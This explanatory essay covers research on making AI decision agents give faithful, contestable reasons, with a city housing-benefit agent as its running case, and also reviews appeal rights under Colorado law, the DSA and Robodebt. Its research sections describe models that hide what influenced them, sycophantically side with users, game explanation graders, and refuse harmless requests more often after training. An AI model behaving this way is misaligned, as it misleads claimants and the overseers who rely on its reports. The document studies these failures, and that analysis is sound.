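The city can now correct the surname bias it found, but its agent's letters may leave out other influences that nobody has thought to test for. If the agent gave its real reasons unprompted, staff wouldn't have to guess which influences to test for. Since late 2025, researchers have tried several ways of training models to do this, mostly on exam questions and everyday chatbot requests.

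### What the training should reward

A contestable reason is specific enough to rebut, it drove the decision, and rebutting it changes the outcome. Let *d(f)* be the decision on a case file *f*, and suppose the letter cites a fact *r*. The reason drove the decision if removing the fact changes the result. The claimant can contest it successfully if adding evidence *e* that disproves the stated ground also changes the result:

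$$d(f \setminus r) \neq d(f) \qquad \text{and} \qquad d(f + e) \neq d(f)$$

When a refusal has several grounds, each sufficient on its own, *r* and *e* have to cover them all. The agent does not always decide the same file the same way, so a changed result here means a large shift in how often it refuses.

An agent can satisfy one condition without the other. The agent grants the claim when staff delete the three transfers from the bank statements, but the claimant cannot delete them herself. She can only add her friend's message, which the agent may ignore. The training methods below reward explanations that match or predict what a model does. None rewards a model for reversing its decision when someone disproves the stated ground, so that ability needs separate evidence.

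### Predicting what a hint did

The simplest method trains a model to predict whether an answer would have been different without a particular piece of text. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) added hints such as "Hint: A" to exam questions for Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, and recorded whether each hint changed the answer and to what. They then trained a copy of the model on these records until it could predict the outcome for new questions.

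The trained copy got the whole outcome right 83.4 percent of the time. Before training, the model scored 8.9 percent, mainly because it hardly ever predicted that a hint would matter. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model trained on the same records, reached 58.1 percent. Li and colleagues take the gap between the two trained models as evidence of *privileged access*, meaning that a model can learn to use information about its own workings that other models lack. They found a smaller gap, 64 percent versus 54, when they altered the numbers that Qwen computes on the way to an answer instead of altering the question.

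In this method, the original model stays unchanged and makes the decisions, and the trained copy explains them. A city could use the same arrangement, but the copy could reveal nothing about the surname until someone asked about it. Li and colleagues also want people to check such explanations against experiments when the stakes are high.

### Rewarding reasoning that reveals the influence

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tried to get the influence mentioned without a question about it. They trained the model's written working:

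1. They add a cue to a question, such as a professor's opinion, and run the model with and without it.
2. A second model, the simulator, reads the working and the answer given with the cue, and predicts the answer without it.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its working to state the cue's influence, with up to ten attempts to make the simulator predict correctly.
4. Training makes the successful versions more likely and the unsuccessful ones less likely, and the cycle starts again.

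The working should mention a cue that changed the answer, and should not blame a cue that made no difference. The main measure combines the two:

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times (1 - \text{false alarm rate})}$$

Recall is the share of influenced answers that the simulator identifies. A model would score zero if it always attributed its answers to the cue or never did.

Training raised the scores of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions about logic, ethics and law. On the logic questions, recall rose from 12 to 87 percent while false alarms stayed below 3 percent. Prompting achieved much less. The largest Qwen model scored 25 points lower with the best prompt than with training, even though one of the prompts described the test in full.

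In one example, a woman asks whether she was wrong to eat her husband's last donut, and the prompt adds that the user thinks she was not. Before training, the model agreed with the user and called the matter minor. After training, it still answered no, but it wrote that eating the donut was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer yes, then added, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective". Hase and Potts intended this, because they reward disclosure and take no position on what a model should rely on. A housing agent trained this way might write that a claimant's surname had counted against her and refuse her anyway. The city would still have to fix the problem that the agent had disclosed.

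The method worked far less well when the researchers replaced planted cues with related questions on the same topic. Simulators became only about two points more accurate, and on two of the four datasets they improved because the model's answers had become more predictable, not because its working had become more informative. Training also did little for cues against an option, such as a note marking it as incorrect. The score for those cues rose from 53 to 57, while the score for cues in favour rose from 34 to 72. This matters for benefit claims because files often contain notes that a document is not acceptable as proof.

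Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts and training favours those with the highest reward. They inserted either a random word or somebody's opinion, such as a teacher's, into a question. Let *I* be 1 if the insertion changed the answer and *M* be 1 if the explanation mentioned it. The reward is

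$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } M = I \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They measured success by the correlation between *I* and *M* over a whole dataset. Suppose an insertion changes 50 answers out of 100, and the model mentions it in 40 of those cases and in 10 of the others. The correlation is then

$$\frac{40 \times 40 - 10 \times 10}{50 \times 50} = 0.6$$

Zero would mean that the mentions carry no information.

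| Model and insertion | Before training | After training | After training, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, random word | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, opinion | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-8B, random word | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B, opinion | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

Both models learned to disclose, but what they learned about random words did not carry over to new datasets. Transfer between the two kinds of insertion was also weak. Training on opinions raised Llama's score for random words to 0.18, while training on random words barely affected its score for opinions. (The discussion in the paper gives these the other way round from its results table.)

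Another problem with the scores is that Cheah and colleagues recorded only once, before training, which insertions mattered, and used those records throughout. A model could therefore earn a higher reward partly because its decisions drifted towards matching the old records, and the researchers did not measure how much this happened.

### Changing the rule or changing the decision

In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a model to describe its general rules instead of explaining single answers. In one conversation, they asked it how it handled a category of requests, such as those that encourage discrimination. In another, they gave it a request of that kind. A judge then scored whether the response followed the stated rule. Training could raise the score by changing the stated rule (*explanation training*), the response (*behaviour training*), or both.

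The researchers first tried this on a task where the truth was known. Llama-3.1-8B learned to imitate 100 biased coins, and for half of them it saw only sequences of heads and tails, never the bias. At first it could produce realistic flips for these coins but could not state their biases. On the 40 coins used for explanation training, the fit between the stated biases and the model's own flips (*R²*) rose from −0.23, which is worse than guessing the average, to 0.65. It reached 0.64 on ten coins held out of that training.

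For real requests, eight copies of the model, each told to take a different moral outlook, acted together as the judge. After explanation training, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash read the model's rules and wrote new requests that the model should refuse if the rules were accurate. The model refused 92 percent of them, up from 36 percent. On 400 borderline requests, the normalized simulatability gain rose from −0.09 to 0.81. Behaviour training cut the success rate of harmful requests on a standard test from 15 to 0.5 percent, but raised refusals of harmless requests from 1 to 10 percent.

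A public body cannot treat explanation training and behaviour training as interchangeable. Suppose the housing agent counts every regular transfer from a private person as income, but the council enacted a different rule. Explanation training would make the agent state the rule it uses, which would help anyone checking the system, but the city would still have to change the decisions. Behaviour training would correct them only if the city supplied the council's rule as the standard, because the agent's own description of its rule has no authority.

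### Explanations that misled the best observers

All these studies use planted hints, invented coins or fixed categories. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looks for behaviour that nobody planted. Its software runs a model 30 times on each of tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real users. An investigator model, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, picks out something unexpected and edits the prompt in 5 to 15 experiments to find the cause. A separate judge checks whether the experiments support the conclusion. Each investigation costs about one or two dollars.

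One investigation tested Google's Gemma-3-27B on a short computer program with two settings called "max" and "min". The model misdescribed what the program would produce in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the settings "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. In another investigation, a model choosing from a list of 14 television shows always picked the first one, *Phineas and Ferb*, and gave the show's fame as the reason. With the show at the end of the list, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

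Karvonen and colleagues used thousands of such investigations to train two Qwen models, one small and one very large, in two separate ways. In the first, a model saw its own response and a proposed edit, then answered yes or no when asked whether the edit would change its behaviour. The correct answer was yes if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it changed it by 15 or less. The training carried over to new investigations, a different source of prompts and planted hints. On new investigations, both models became about as good at ranking which edits would matter as Claude Opus 4.8 was when it read the same transcript.

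Good ranking did not always produce good yes-or-no answers. Before training, the small model answered yes to almost everything. After training, it recognised 82 percent of the answers that a user's opinion had changed, with a false-alarm rate of 9 percent, but its false-alarm rate for exam hints was still 53 percent. The large model answered no too often and recognised only 11 percent of the answers that a user's opinion had changed.

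The second kind of training was closer to what a refusal letter needs. The researchers asked the model why it behaved as it did and trained it to reply with the investigation's findings, including the causes, the supporting experiments and the ideas those experiments had ruled out. Five observer models, from the small Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, then predicted the effect of various edits, both with and without access to these explanations.

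Explanations from the untrained models made no difference. Explanations from the trained models helped the weakest observers but made the strongest ones less accurate. The trained models cited specific experiments with great confidence and often got the details wrong. Weak observers could predict almost nothing from the transcript, so even a flawed explanation could help them, but strong observers already predicted well and sometimes abandoned a correct judgement after reading one.

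The results with planted hints were mixed too. The large model's explanations were right about whether the hint had influenced its answer 68 percent of the time, up from 59 percent and slightly above Opus. The small model did not improve. Its explanations attributed the answer to the user's opinion in 84 percent of the cases where the opinion had influenced it and in 82 percent of those where it had not.

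Karvonen and colleagues think these tests may underrate the training. Where an investigation had found a single clear trigger, the trained models' explanations mentioned it more often than before. The researchers call this evidence preliminary because the same software had produced both the training material and the test. Their results probably differ from the positive results of Mayne and colleagues because the cases were long, untidy conversations instead of standardised descriptions. A benefit claim resembles both kinds of case, since it combines a standard form with months of bank statements.

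For now, a trained model is better at answering "would a different surname have changed this?" than "why did you refuse?". But the researchers acknowledge that anyone who can ask the first question can usually rerun the file with another surname and get a definite answer.

The study also casts doubt on privileged access. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each learned to predict the other's behaviour as well as the other learned to predict its own. Li and colleagues had found the opposite with much the same pair of models, and nobody has explained the difference. If the newer result holds, a city need not rely on its supplier's model to explain itself, because another company's model could learn to explain its behaviour equally well.

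Karvonen and colleagues gave Opus three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words or labelled features, but none improved its predictions either. The outputs usually described both the feature that mattered and the behaviour. But one tool's descriptions included the claim that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6 percent of the edits that had an effect.

### Reasons written for the grader

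Training of this kind needs a way to score explanations, and a model may learn to score well without making its explanations more informative. Cheah and colleagues used software that looked for a word inserted into the question. In one example, inserting "tutorially" changed Llama's answer to a question about a man giving directions. The trained model earned its reward by writing that he need not worry about being organised "in a tutorially fashion", but a reader could not tell from this that the word had changed the answer. The researchers checked whether models were copying long stretches of the question and found no increase, but that check could not catch an explanation like this one.

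The jury that Pres and colleagues used was also too easy to satisfy. In early versions, the model tended to give "be safe" as its rule for everything, which is consistent with almost any response. Later versions required concrete rules, but some of the rules the model gave were strange. When asked how it handled requests about AI identity and human control, the trained model answered that it would not explain how to hack credit card systems or describe suicide methods. It then agreed to write a policy giving an AI assistant ultimate control over a company's projects. The jury gave this a perfect score for consistency, although its instructions were to fail any rule unrelated to the request. Such a rule may still help an observer predict that the model will comply with most requests, but nobody could use it to dispute a response.

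A housing agent could learn to do the same. If caseworkers give higher ratings to letters with dates and amounts, it will include them whether or not they affected the decision. The city would do better to base the reward on what happens when it reruns the case. Even then, if a model predicts the outcome of the rerun from the letter, the results of Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a weak model might reward letters that would mislead a better reader.

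### Decisions simplified to suit the explanation

An explanation can also become accurate because the decisions have become cruder. Pres and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses a request if and only if it contains the word "bomb". This rule is easy to explain, but it would refuse a historian who uses the word and help a criminal who avoids it. They had to add a separate reward for engaging with requests, because a model can be entirely consistent by refusing everything and reporting that it does. They also warn that their training may discourage strategies that work well but are hard to put into words.

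The measured losses are small so far. Their models stayed within about two points of their original score on a general exam, and Hase and Potts's models usually lost no more than one or two points of accuracy. But a general exam would not reveal that a benefits agent had stopped distinguishing loans from wages. The rule "Every regular transfer from a private person is income" is specific, its results are easy to predict, and it accurately describes what such an agent does. By those measures it could score higher than the council's actual rule, which requires someone to find out what each payment was for.

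A council may reasonably prefer a simple rule, such as accepting only loans recorded in writing. But such a rule should not result unnoticed from training, because nobody voted for it.

One safeguard is to keep a model's decisions fixed while training its explanations. Karvonen and colleagues tried this with the small Qwen model by penalising any departure from its original responses to ordinary prompts. Its behaviour hardly changed, and it still learned to predict the effects of edits, though no better than before. A city could therefore add such training after testing the agent's decisions. The training would also preserve the agent's mistakes, so the city would have to correct those first.

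### Computing the decision from arguments

Another approach avoids asking a model to report its reasons. Software calculates the decision from a list of arguments that people can read and edit, so the list is the explanation. One such structure is a *quantitative bipolar argumentation framework*, which has four parts:

$$Q = \langle \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{R}^-, \mathcal{R}^+, \tau \rangle$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is a set of arguments, $\mathcal{R}^-$ records which arguments attack which, $\mathcal{R}^+$ records which support which, and $\tau$ gives each argument a *base score* between 0 and 1 for how convincing it is on its own. No argument may both attack and support the same argument.

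The software then works out each argument's final strength, starting with those that nothing attacks or supports. A common method first combines several attackers, or several supporters, with strengths $v_1, \dots, v_n$ into a single number:

$$F = 1 - (1 - v_1)(1 - v_2)\cdots(1 - v_n)$$

If there are none, *F* is 0. Let *a* be the combined attack on an argument, *s* its combined support and *b* its base score. Its strength is

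$$\sigma = \begin{cases} b - b\,(a - s) & \text{if } a > s \\ b + (1 - b)(s - a) & \text{if } s \geq a \end{cases}$$

In the housing case, let the main argument be "refuse the claim for undeclared income", with a base score of 0.5, and let the city refuse if its final strength is above 0.5. One argument supports refusal: the transfers were regular and came from a private person (0.6). Another attacks it: the transfers repaid a loan (0.9). The attack applies only if the file contains evidence of a loan. These scores are invented, but the arithmetic is real:

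| Evidence of a loan in the file | Support | Attack | Strength of refusal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0 | 0.80 | Refuse |
| Friend's message giving the amounts | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.35 | Grant |
| Friend's message without amounts | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.58 | Refuse |
| The same message and a record of the original payment | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.38 | Grant |

In the third row, a new argument that the message is too vague, with a score of 0.5, attacks the loan argument and halves its score to 0.45. In the last row, the payment record adds a second argument against refusal, with a score of 0.7. Together, the two arguments against refusal score 1 − 0.55 × 0.30, or about 0.84. The claimant could see that the vague message was the problem and that the payment record would overcome it.

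Weighing reasons like this can also misapply the law. Suppose the city adds two more supporting arguments, each scored 0.6, that the amounts were equal and that they arrived a month apart. The combined support is then 1 − 0.4³, or about 0.94, which outweighs the detailed message at 0.90. The city would refuse a claimant who had proved her loan because of several weak signs of income that are equally good signs of loan repayment. The council's rule excludes loan repayments, so a proven loan should have a score of 1, which brings the refusal back below 0.5. Anyone reading the structure could find this fault and correct it.

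*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) describes ArgEval, a system built on this idea and tested on treatment recommendations for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model reads four clinical guidelines, writes general arguments for and against each treatment, scores each argument and states when it applies. For a particular patient, the model only extracts facts such as age and tumour location. Software then removes the arguments that do not apply and calculates how strongly to recommend each treatment.

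The test covered nine treatments for 360 invented patients, with correct answers taken from rules that a cancer specialist helped write. The best version of ArgEval matched 88.2 percent of the answers, compared with 86.3 percent when the same model, Qwen3-30B, recommended treatments directly. With a different model, gpt-oss-20b, ArgEval's best result was 84.9 percent, compared with 87.8 percent for direct recommendations. ArgEval's settings made a larger difference than the choice between ArgEval and direct recommendations, since its 16 versions ranged from 44 to 88 percent. The scoring was also generous, because a strength of exactly 0.5 appears to count as correct whatever the answer, and half the versions give a treatment that strength when no argument applies to it.

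The researchers also corrected a version that matched 80.1 percent of the answers, after looking at one patient for whom it had recommended two unsuitable treatments. They adjusted the scores of the arguments about one form of radiotherapy, and clarified two descriptions so that the model would recognise when a tumour's location ruled out surgery. These edits required no retraining and raised the match across all patients to 87.8 percent. Dejl and colleagues call this *global contestability* because a correction made in one case improves others, which is what Abiri wanted published precedents to do.

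However, the researchers already knew the right answers when they made the edits, and the invented patients differed in only a few characteristics, so a fix for one was likely to work for many. A bad edit would affect just as many cases. A claimant should be able to propose an edit, but only someone with authority over the rule should be able to approve it.

ArgEval's explanation is faithful to its calculation, but a language model still supplies the inputs. In the housing case, the model would write and score the arguments before seeing any claimant's file, so the claimant's surname could not influence them. Her surname could still influence how the model reads her file, such as whether it records an unexplained transfer as a possible loan. She would at least see that entry and could dispute it.

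### Evidence and insistence

New evidence changes an ArgEval decision because the software has a place to put it. A language model that decides directly may ignore the friend's message, or it may give way to a claimant who simply keeps insisting. Researchers call a model's tendency to side with the user *sycophancy*. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) splits the problem into two conditions. Write $\pi(\cdot \mid P, C, Q)$ for the probabilities of a model's possible answers to question *Q*, given pressure *P* and evidence *C*:

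$$\pi(\cdot \mid P, C, Q) = \pi(\cdot \mid \varnothing, C, Q) \qquad\qquad \pi(\cdot \mid P, C, Q) \neq \pi(\cdot \mid P, C', Q)$$

The first equation requires the answer to stay the same under pressure when the evidence hasn't changed. The second requires the answer to change when different evidence, *C′*, replaces the original. Each condition has its own term in the training reward because a model could resist pressure perfectly by ignoring everything, including the evidence. But the second condition is weak, because any change in the answer satisfies it, including one in the wrong direction.

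Training a model only to stand firm can backfire. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that reducing sycophancy without deciding how much weight a user's information deserves makes models less responsive to context in general. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) proposes a two-turn test for this, in which the model answers a question and then receives either a bare challenge, such as "are you sure?", or a note containing relevant evidence. A model that kept its answer in both cases would look steady if the test used only challenges.

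*Resist, Update, Reject* (2026) also tests whether the model disregards a source described as unreliable. Models do not judge sources well by default. The paper cites a finding by Ashkinaze and colleagues that models gave a source's popularity about twice as much weight as its reliability. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), a study of moral questions, found that eight models weighed identical content differently depending on who had supposedly supplied it. The more capable models resisted a majority but yielded to a unanimous group. A claimant might therefore do better if her lawyer repeats her account on headed paper than if she writes the same thing herself.

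For the housing agent, the useful tests would keep the file the same and vary only the reply:

| What the claimant sends | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| A message insisting that the decision is wrong | Keep the refusal |
| Her friend's message explaining the loan | Grant the claim |
| A genuine receipt for something unrelated | Keep the refusal |
| Her own account of when and why she lent the money | Treat it as evidence, and ask for more if needed |

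The receipt would expose an agent that changes its decision whenever a user attaches a document. The claimant's own account is the hardest case because it resembles insistence but contains new facts. Someone who lent cash may have no other evidence. Training an agent to discount whatever users assert could leave such a claimant worse off than before the training, even if the agent scored better at resisting pressure.

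*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) offers a remedy that needs no retraining. The agent writes down its claims, evidence and confidence before it reads the user's next message. Once people know how things turned out, they tend to reinterpret how strong the evidence looked, and an earlier record makes that harder. The city's longer letter already contains such a record, because it is written before the claimant replies and lists the evidence that would change the decision. If she sends her friend's message and the agent refuses her again, anyone can compare the new refusal with that list.

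## How appeals are heard and who uses them

The housing claimant has a letter that names the three transfers and a message from her friend that confirms the loan. She still has to get the message in time to someone who is allowed to consider new evidence and change the result. She also has to pay her rent while she waits. If she wins, the city must also decide whether to correct only her claim or also how its agent treats loans.

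### The route from notice to remedy

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies from 1 January 2027 to decisions about jobs, housing, credit, public benefits and several other matters. When an automated system materially influences a decision against someone, the deployer must notify them within 30 days. If they ask, the deployer must also tell them how to correct inaccurate data and offer them human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

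Draft rules that the Colorado Attorney General (2026) filed in August fill in the steps:

1. The person uses an online form or another simple method to say what she disputes and attach evidence.
2. The deployer confirms receipt within 10 days and, where possible, suspends the adverse decision until the review ends.
3. A trained reviewer considers the case. Whenever feasible, this is someone who did not make the original decision and does not work under the person who did.
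4. Within 45 days, the deployer sends her the result, with reasons that address her evidence instead of repeating the system's general logic.
5. The deployer keeps a record of who reviewed the case, when, on what evidence and why they decided as they did.

An interim draft followed in October, and the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* gives the start of 2027 as the deadline for final rules.

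Suspending the decision during the review helps people who already receive a benefit far more than first-time applicants. A tenant whose benefit the city wants to stop would keep receiving it, but a first-time applicant has no benefit to continue and could owe another month's rent before the 45 days are up.

Colorado's law lets people correct wrong facts, but not "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". The claimant's bank statements are accurate, and she disputes only what the agent concluded from them, so she would probably need a review instead of a correction. In *Making review rights usable*, Contestability's comment on the October draft, Kerry Thornhill asks the state to keep corrections and reviews separate. Thornhill also asks for reasons specific to the decision, because a rejected applicant can't act on a phrase like "employment information".

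The *standard of review* determines how closely the reviewer examines the original decision. Colorado's draft illustrates this with invented cases. In the first, a shop refuses someone a credit card, and the reviewer need only check that the software worked and that her credit score was below the limit. In the second, a landlord declines to renew a lease because of recorded violations, but the tenant has proof that an investigation cleared him of some of them. The software never had that information, so the reviewer must consider the proof rather than only check the software. In a third case, the software may have failed, and if the landlord cannot repair it, the reviewer must make a new decision from the evidence. The housing claimant needs the second kind of review, because under the first a reviewer could truthfully report that her city's agent had worked as designed.

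### Who can refuse a review

The words "commercially reasonable" could remove much of this protection. *Colorado Amends Its Artificial Intelligence Law*, by the employment law firm Littler, suggests that employers may have a reasonable argument for refusing review where running a parallel human process would mean the automation was no longer worth its cost. SIFMA (2026), a trade association for the American securities industry, wants the rules to let businesses refuse review of some high-volume decisions, such as rejected job and credit card applications.

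Having many decisions to make is a weak reason for a deployer to refuse a review. It reviews only the decisions that people challenge, and a mistake in a system that decides thousands of cases is likely to affect more people. The August draft requires the deployer to prove that a review would be unreasonable, and presumes that a review is reasonable when someone faces a severe and irreversible loss of a basic need such as housing. The deployer can rebut that presumption by showing that a review could not change the outcome, but this would be hard to know without looking at the person's evidence, which is most of the work of a review.

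Someone who is refused a review cannot sue under the Colorado law. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and usually has to give the deployer 60 days to fix the problem first. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need two-fifths of one full-time employee. The law exempts content moderation and, for most purposes, health providers and insurers covered by federal health privacy law. It covers decisions about public benefits, but it defines a deployer as a person "doing business in Colorado", so a city office might argue that it is not a deployer.

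Other schemes make different choices about who reviews a decision and what a successful challenge achieves:

| Scheme | Who reviews | Time limit for a reply | If the person wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | The platform, not solely by automated means | None fixed | The platform reverses its decision |
| Digital Services Act, Article 21 | A certified outside body | Normally 90 days | The platform may still decline to comply |
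| EU Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | The platform | Two weeks | The platform corrects the decision or pays compensation, and must prevent a repeat |
| Colorado's August draft | A person chosen by the deployer | 45 days | The reviewer overrides the decision |
| US federal rules for high-impact AI | A person at the agency | "Timely" | Depends on the agency's own procedure |

The Platform Work Directive covers people who work through apps, such as drivers and couriers, and EU countries had to write it into national law by 2 December 2026. It goes further than the others both in how decisions are made and in what must follow a wrong one. A person must take any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, which the Dutch authority said should have happened at Uber. When a decision is found to infringe a worker's rights, the platform must take steps to avoid similar decisions, if necessary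 by changing the system or no longer using it. The company reviews its own decisions, though workers' representatives can request a review on a worker's behalf.

The American rules come from a 2025 memorandum by the White House budget office, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. They require federal agencies to offer human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate, when AI is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone. An agency's chief AI officer can waive this requirement. The memorandum's 2024 predecessor also required agencies to notify people harmed by such decisions. The 2025 version dropped that duty, so people may not know they have anything to appeal.

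### Complaints against platforms

The Digital Services Act has produced by far the most data. Under Article 20, users have at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, whether it removed their own post or left up one they had reported. In the Act's first two years, platforms reversed 30 percent of the 165 million decisions that users challenged in this way, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Figures for later in that period are higher. In the second half of 2025, the largest platforms at least partly reversed their decisions in 17.7 million of the 45.3 million complaints for which they disclosed a result, or 39.1 percent, according to *DSA appeals*, an analysis of their official reports. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but did not break down the outcomes.

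Users can also go to one of nine certified outside bodies under Article 21, usually for free, while the platform pays. Appeals Centre Europe, which handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller services, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026. About half fell within its remit. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) divides its decisions as follows:

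| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed the content and disagreed with the platform | 1,714 | 17% |
| Reviewed the content and agreed with the platform | 1,193 | 12% |
| Never received the content, so decided for the user by default | 7,378 | 72% |

The centre therefore disagreed with platforms in 59 percent of the cases it could examine. Counting defaults as disagreements would raise the figure to 88 percent, but a default does not show whether the platform was wrong. A default may not help the user either, because the centre's decisions are not binding. People who had lost their accounts fared worst. They brought more than 5,000 eligible disputes, but the centre saw the content in fewer than 150.

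The platforms give reasons for withholding content. According to Black Belt News Network, YouTube told reporters in 2025 that the centre had not put in place the privacy safeguards needed to share users' data. YouTube has since begun to send some. The centre replies that platforms sometimes claim they cannot find the content even when the user has supplied all the agreed details.

Winning an appeal often does not change what the platform does. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues report figures from User Rights, a Berlin dispute body where two of them work. TikTok ended up handling the content as the body recommended in nearly 90 percent of cases, but Meta's platforms did so in about 13 percent. Complainants got what they had asked for 69 percent of the time at TikTok and less than 7 percent of the time at Meta. Both companies are subject to the same law,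 so the difference must come largely from how they treat the process and which cases reach it.

Few people take an appeal this far. Appeals Centre Europe averaged 65 days per decision and accepts forms in seven languages, although the EU has 24. Tech Policy Press' *The DSA's Sleeping Giant Is Waking Up*, which gives the centre's own view, argues that people use these bodies once they know about them. The number of disputes grew ninefold in a year, partly because the centre began to accept disputes about Instagram and about suspended accounts. Organised groups also account for some of the growth, and the centre credits them with its busiest month. Nearly two-fifths of eligible disputes came from people or organisations who wanted someone else's content taken down. Someone who loses a single account lacks the practice at filing disputes that a campaign group gets from reporting hate speech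 every week.

### Having to disprove a machine's claim

An appeal also depends on who has to prove what. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, the welfare agency asked people to explain any gap between their averaged income and what they had reported, sometimes years later. If they did not reply or could no longer find their payslips, the agency used the average to calculate a debt and began collecting it.

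This reversed the normal rule that a government demanding money must show that someone owes it. The agency had no evidence of what people had earned in any particular fortnight and relied on their failure to provide it. People who had worked irregular hours for several employers were the least likely to be able to provide it, and averaging was also most likely to be wrong about them. In November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded that averaging alone could not establish a debt. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

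In the housing claim, however, the city may reasonably ask the claimant to explain the transfers, because applicants normally have to show that they qualify for a benefit and only she can know about an informal loan. But the city should have to say why it suspects the transfers are income, and should accept the kind of evidence that people in her position can be expected to have. If it had paid her for a year and then demanded the money back, it should have to prove that the transfers were income.

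Under Colorado's draft, if a deployer obtained a fact about a person from someone else and has no documents to support it, the person's word that it is wrong is enough. This rule could have stopped many Robodebt notices, because the Australian agency had tax records for the whole year but no documents for the fortnights in dispute.

### What a reversal rate measures

A city that reverses half of the refusals it reviews may seem to be wrong half the time. Suppose its agent refuses 10,000 claims, 200 people appeal and 100 win. The reversal rate is 50 percent, but nobody has looked at the other 9,800 refusals. Let *N* be the number of refusals, *A* the number of appeals and *R* the number of reversals. If every appeal reached the right result, the share of refusals that were wrong lies between

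$$\frac{R}{N} = \frac{100}{10{,}000} = 1\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{R + (N - A)}{N} = \frac{9{,}900}{10{,}000} = 99\%$$

The true figure would be at the lower end of the range if everyone the city wrongly refused had appealed and won, and at the upper end if everyone who did not appeal had also been wrongly refused. It is very probably nearer the lower end, but we cannot tell how near from the appeals.

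A change in the reversal rate does not show whether decisions are getting better. The rate would fall if the agent improved, but also if a simpler form led more people with hopeless cases to appeal. It would rise if only people with lawyers appealed. A reversal also does not always mean that the original decision was careless, since the claimant may win with a message that the agent did not have when it decided.

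In American health insurance, a large share of denials can go unexamined. Many insurers require patients to get approval before treatment, and some use software to help decide. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* (2025), by the health policy research organisation KFF, covers the private plans that provide Medicare, the public insurance for older people. The plans fully or partly denied 3.2 million requests. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7 percent of the denials, and the plans at least partly reversed 81.7 percent of those. Nobody appealed the other 2.8 million or so. By the formula above, the share of all denials that the plans should have reversed could be anything from about 10 to 98 percent.

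These figures do not separate denials that involved AI from those that did not. In a 2023 lawsuit, families of patients accused UnitedHealth of using an algorithm called nH Predict to cut off nursing care. They alleged that patients won more than 90 percent of appeals against such denials, but that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appealed. UnitedHealth replied that it does not use the tool to make coverage decisions. Even if both numbers are right, the high success rate is weak evidence about the algorithm's accuracy, because people who appeal while seriously ill are likely to be those with the clearest cases or the most help. The low appeal rate is more worrying, because an insurer that expects two challenges per thousand denials saves money on the rest whether or not they are correct.

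### Explanations that make people less likely to appeal

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found in experiments that Americans considered proceedings before a human judge fairer than the same proceedings before an AI. The gap narrowed when the AI gave the parties a hearing and made decisions they could interpret. In some circumstances, participants rated an AI judge with these features at least as fair as a human judge without them. They preferred human judges mainly because they expected them to be more accurate and thorough, and less because they thought an AI would not let them speak or would not understand their point of view.

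In a 2026 study described in the ResponseSource press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 adults in Britain to imagine losing a court case that a judge had decided with the help of AI. One group was told how the AI worked, another was told how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation. On a seven-point scale, confidence in the reliability of the process was 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. The intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among people told how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those told how it had reached its recommendation.

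The press release presents this as good news for courts, and it may be. If a ruling is right and its reasons are clear, an appeal wastes the loser's time and money. But the same fall in appeals can come about in very different ways. Take 1,000 refusals, 100 of them wrong, with invented numbers of appeals:

| Letter | Appeals by the 900 correctly refused | Appeals by the 100 wrongly refused | Total |
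|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Explains the grounds for the refusal | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Only reassures people about the system | 162 | 18 | 180 |

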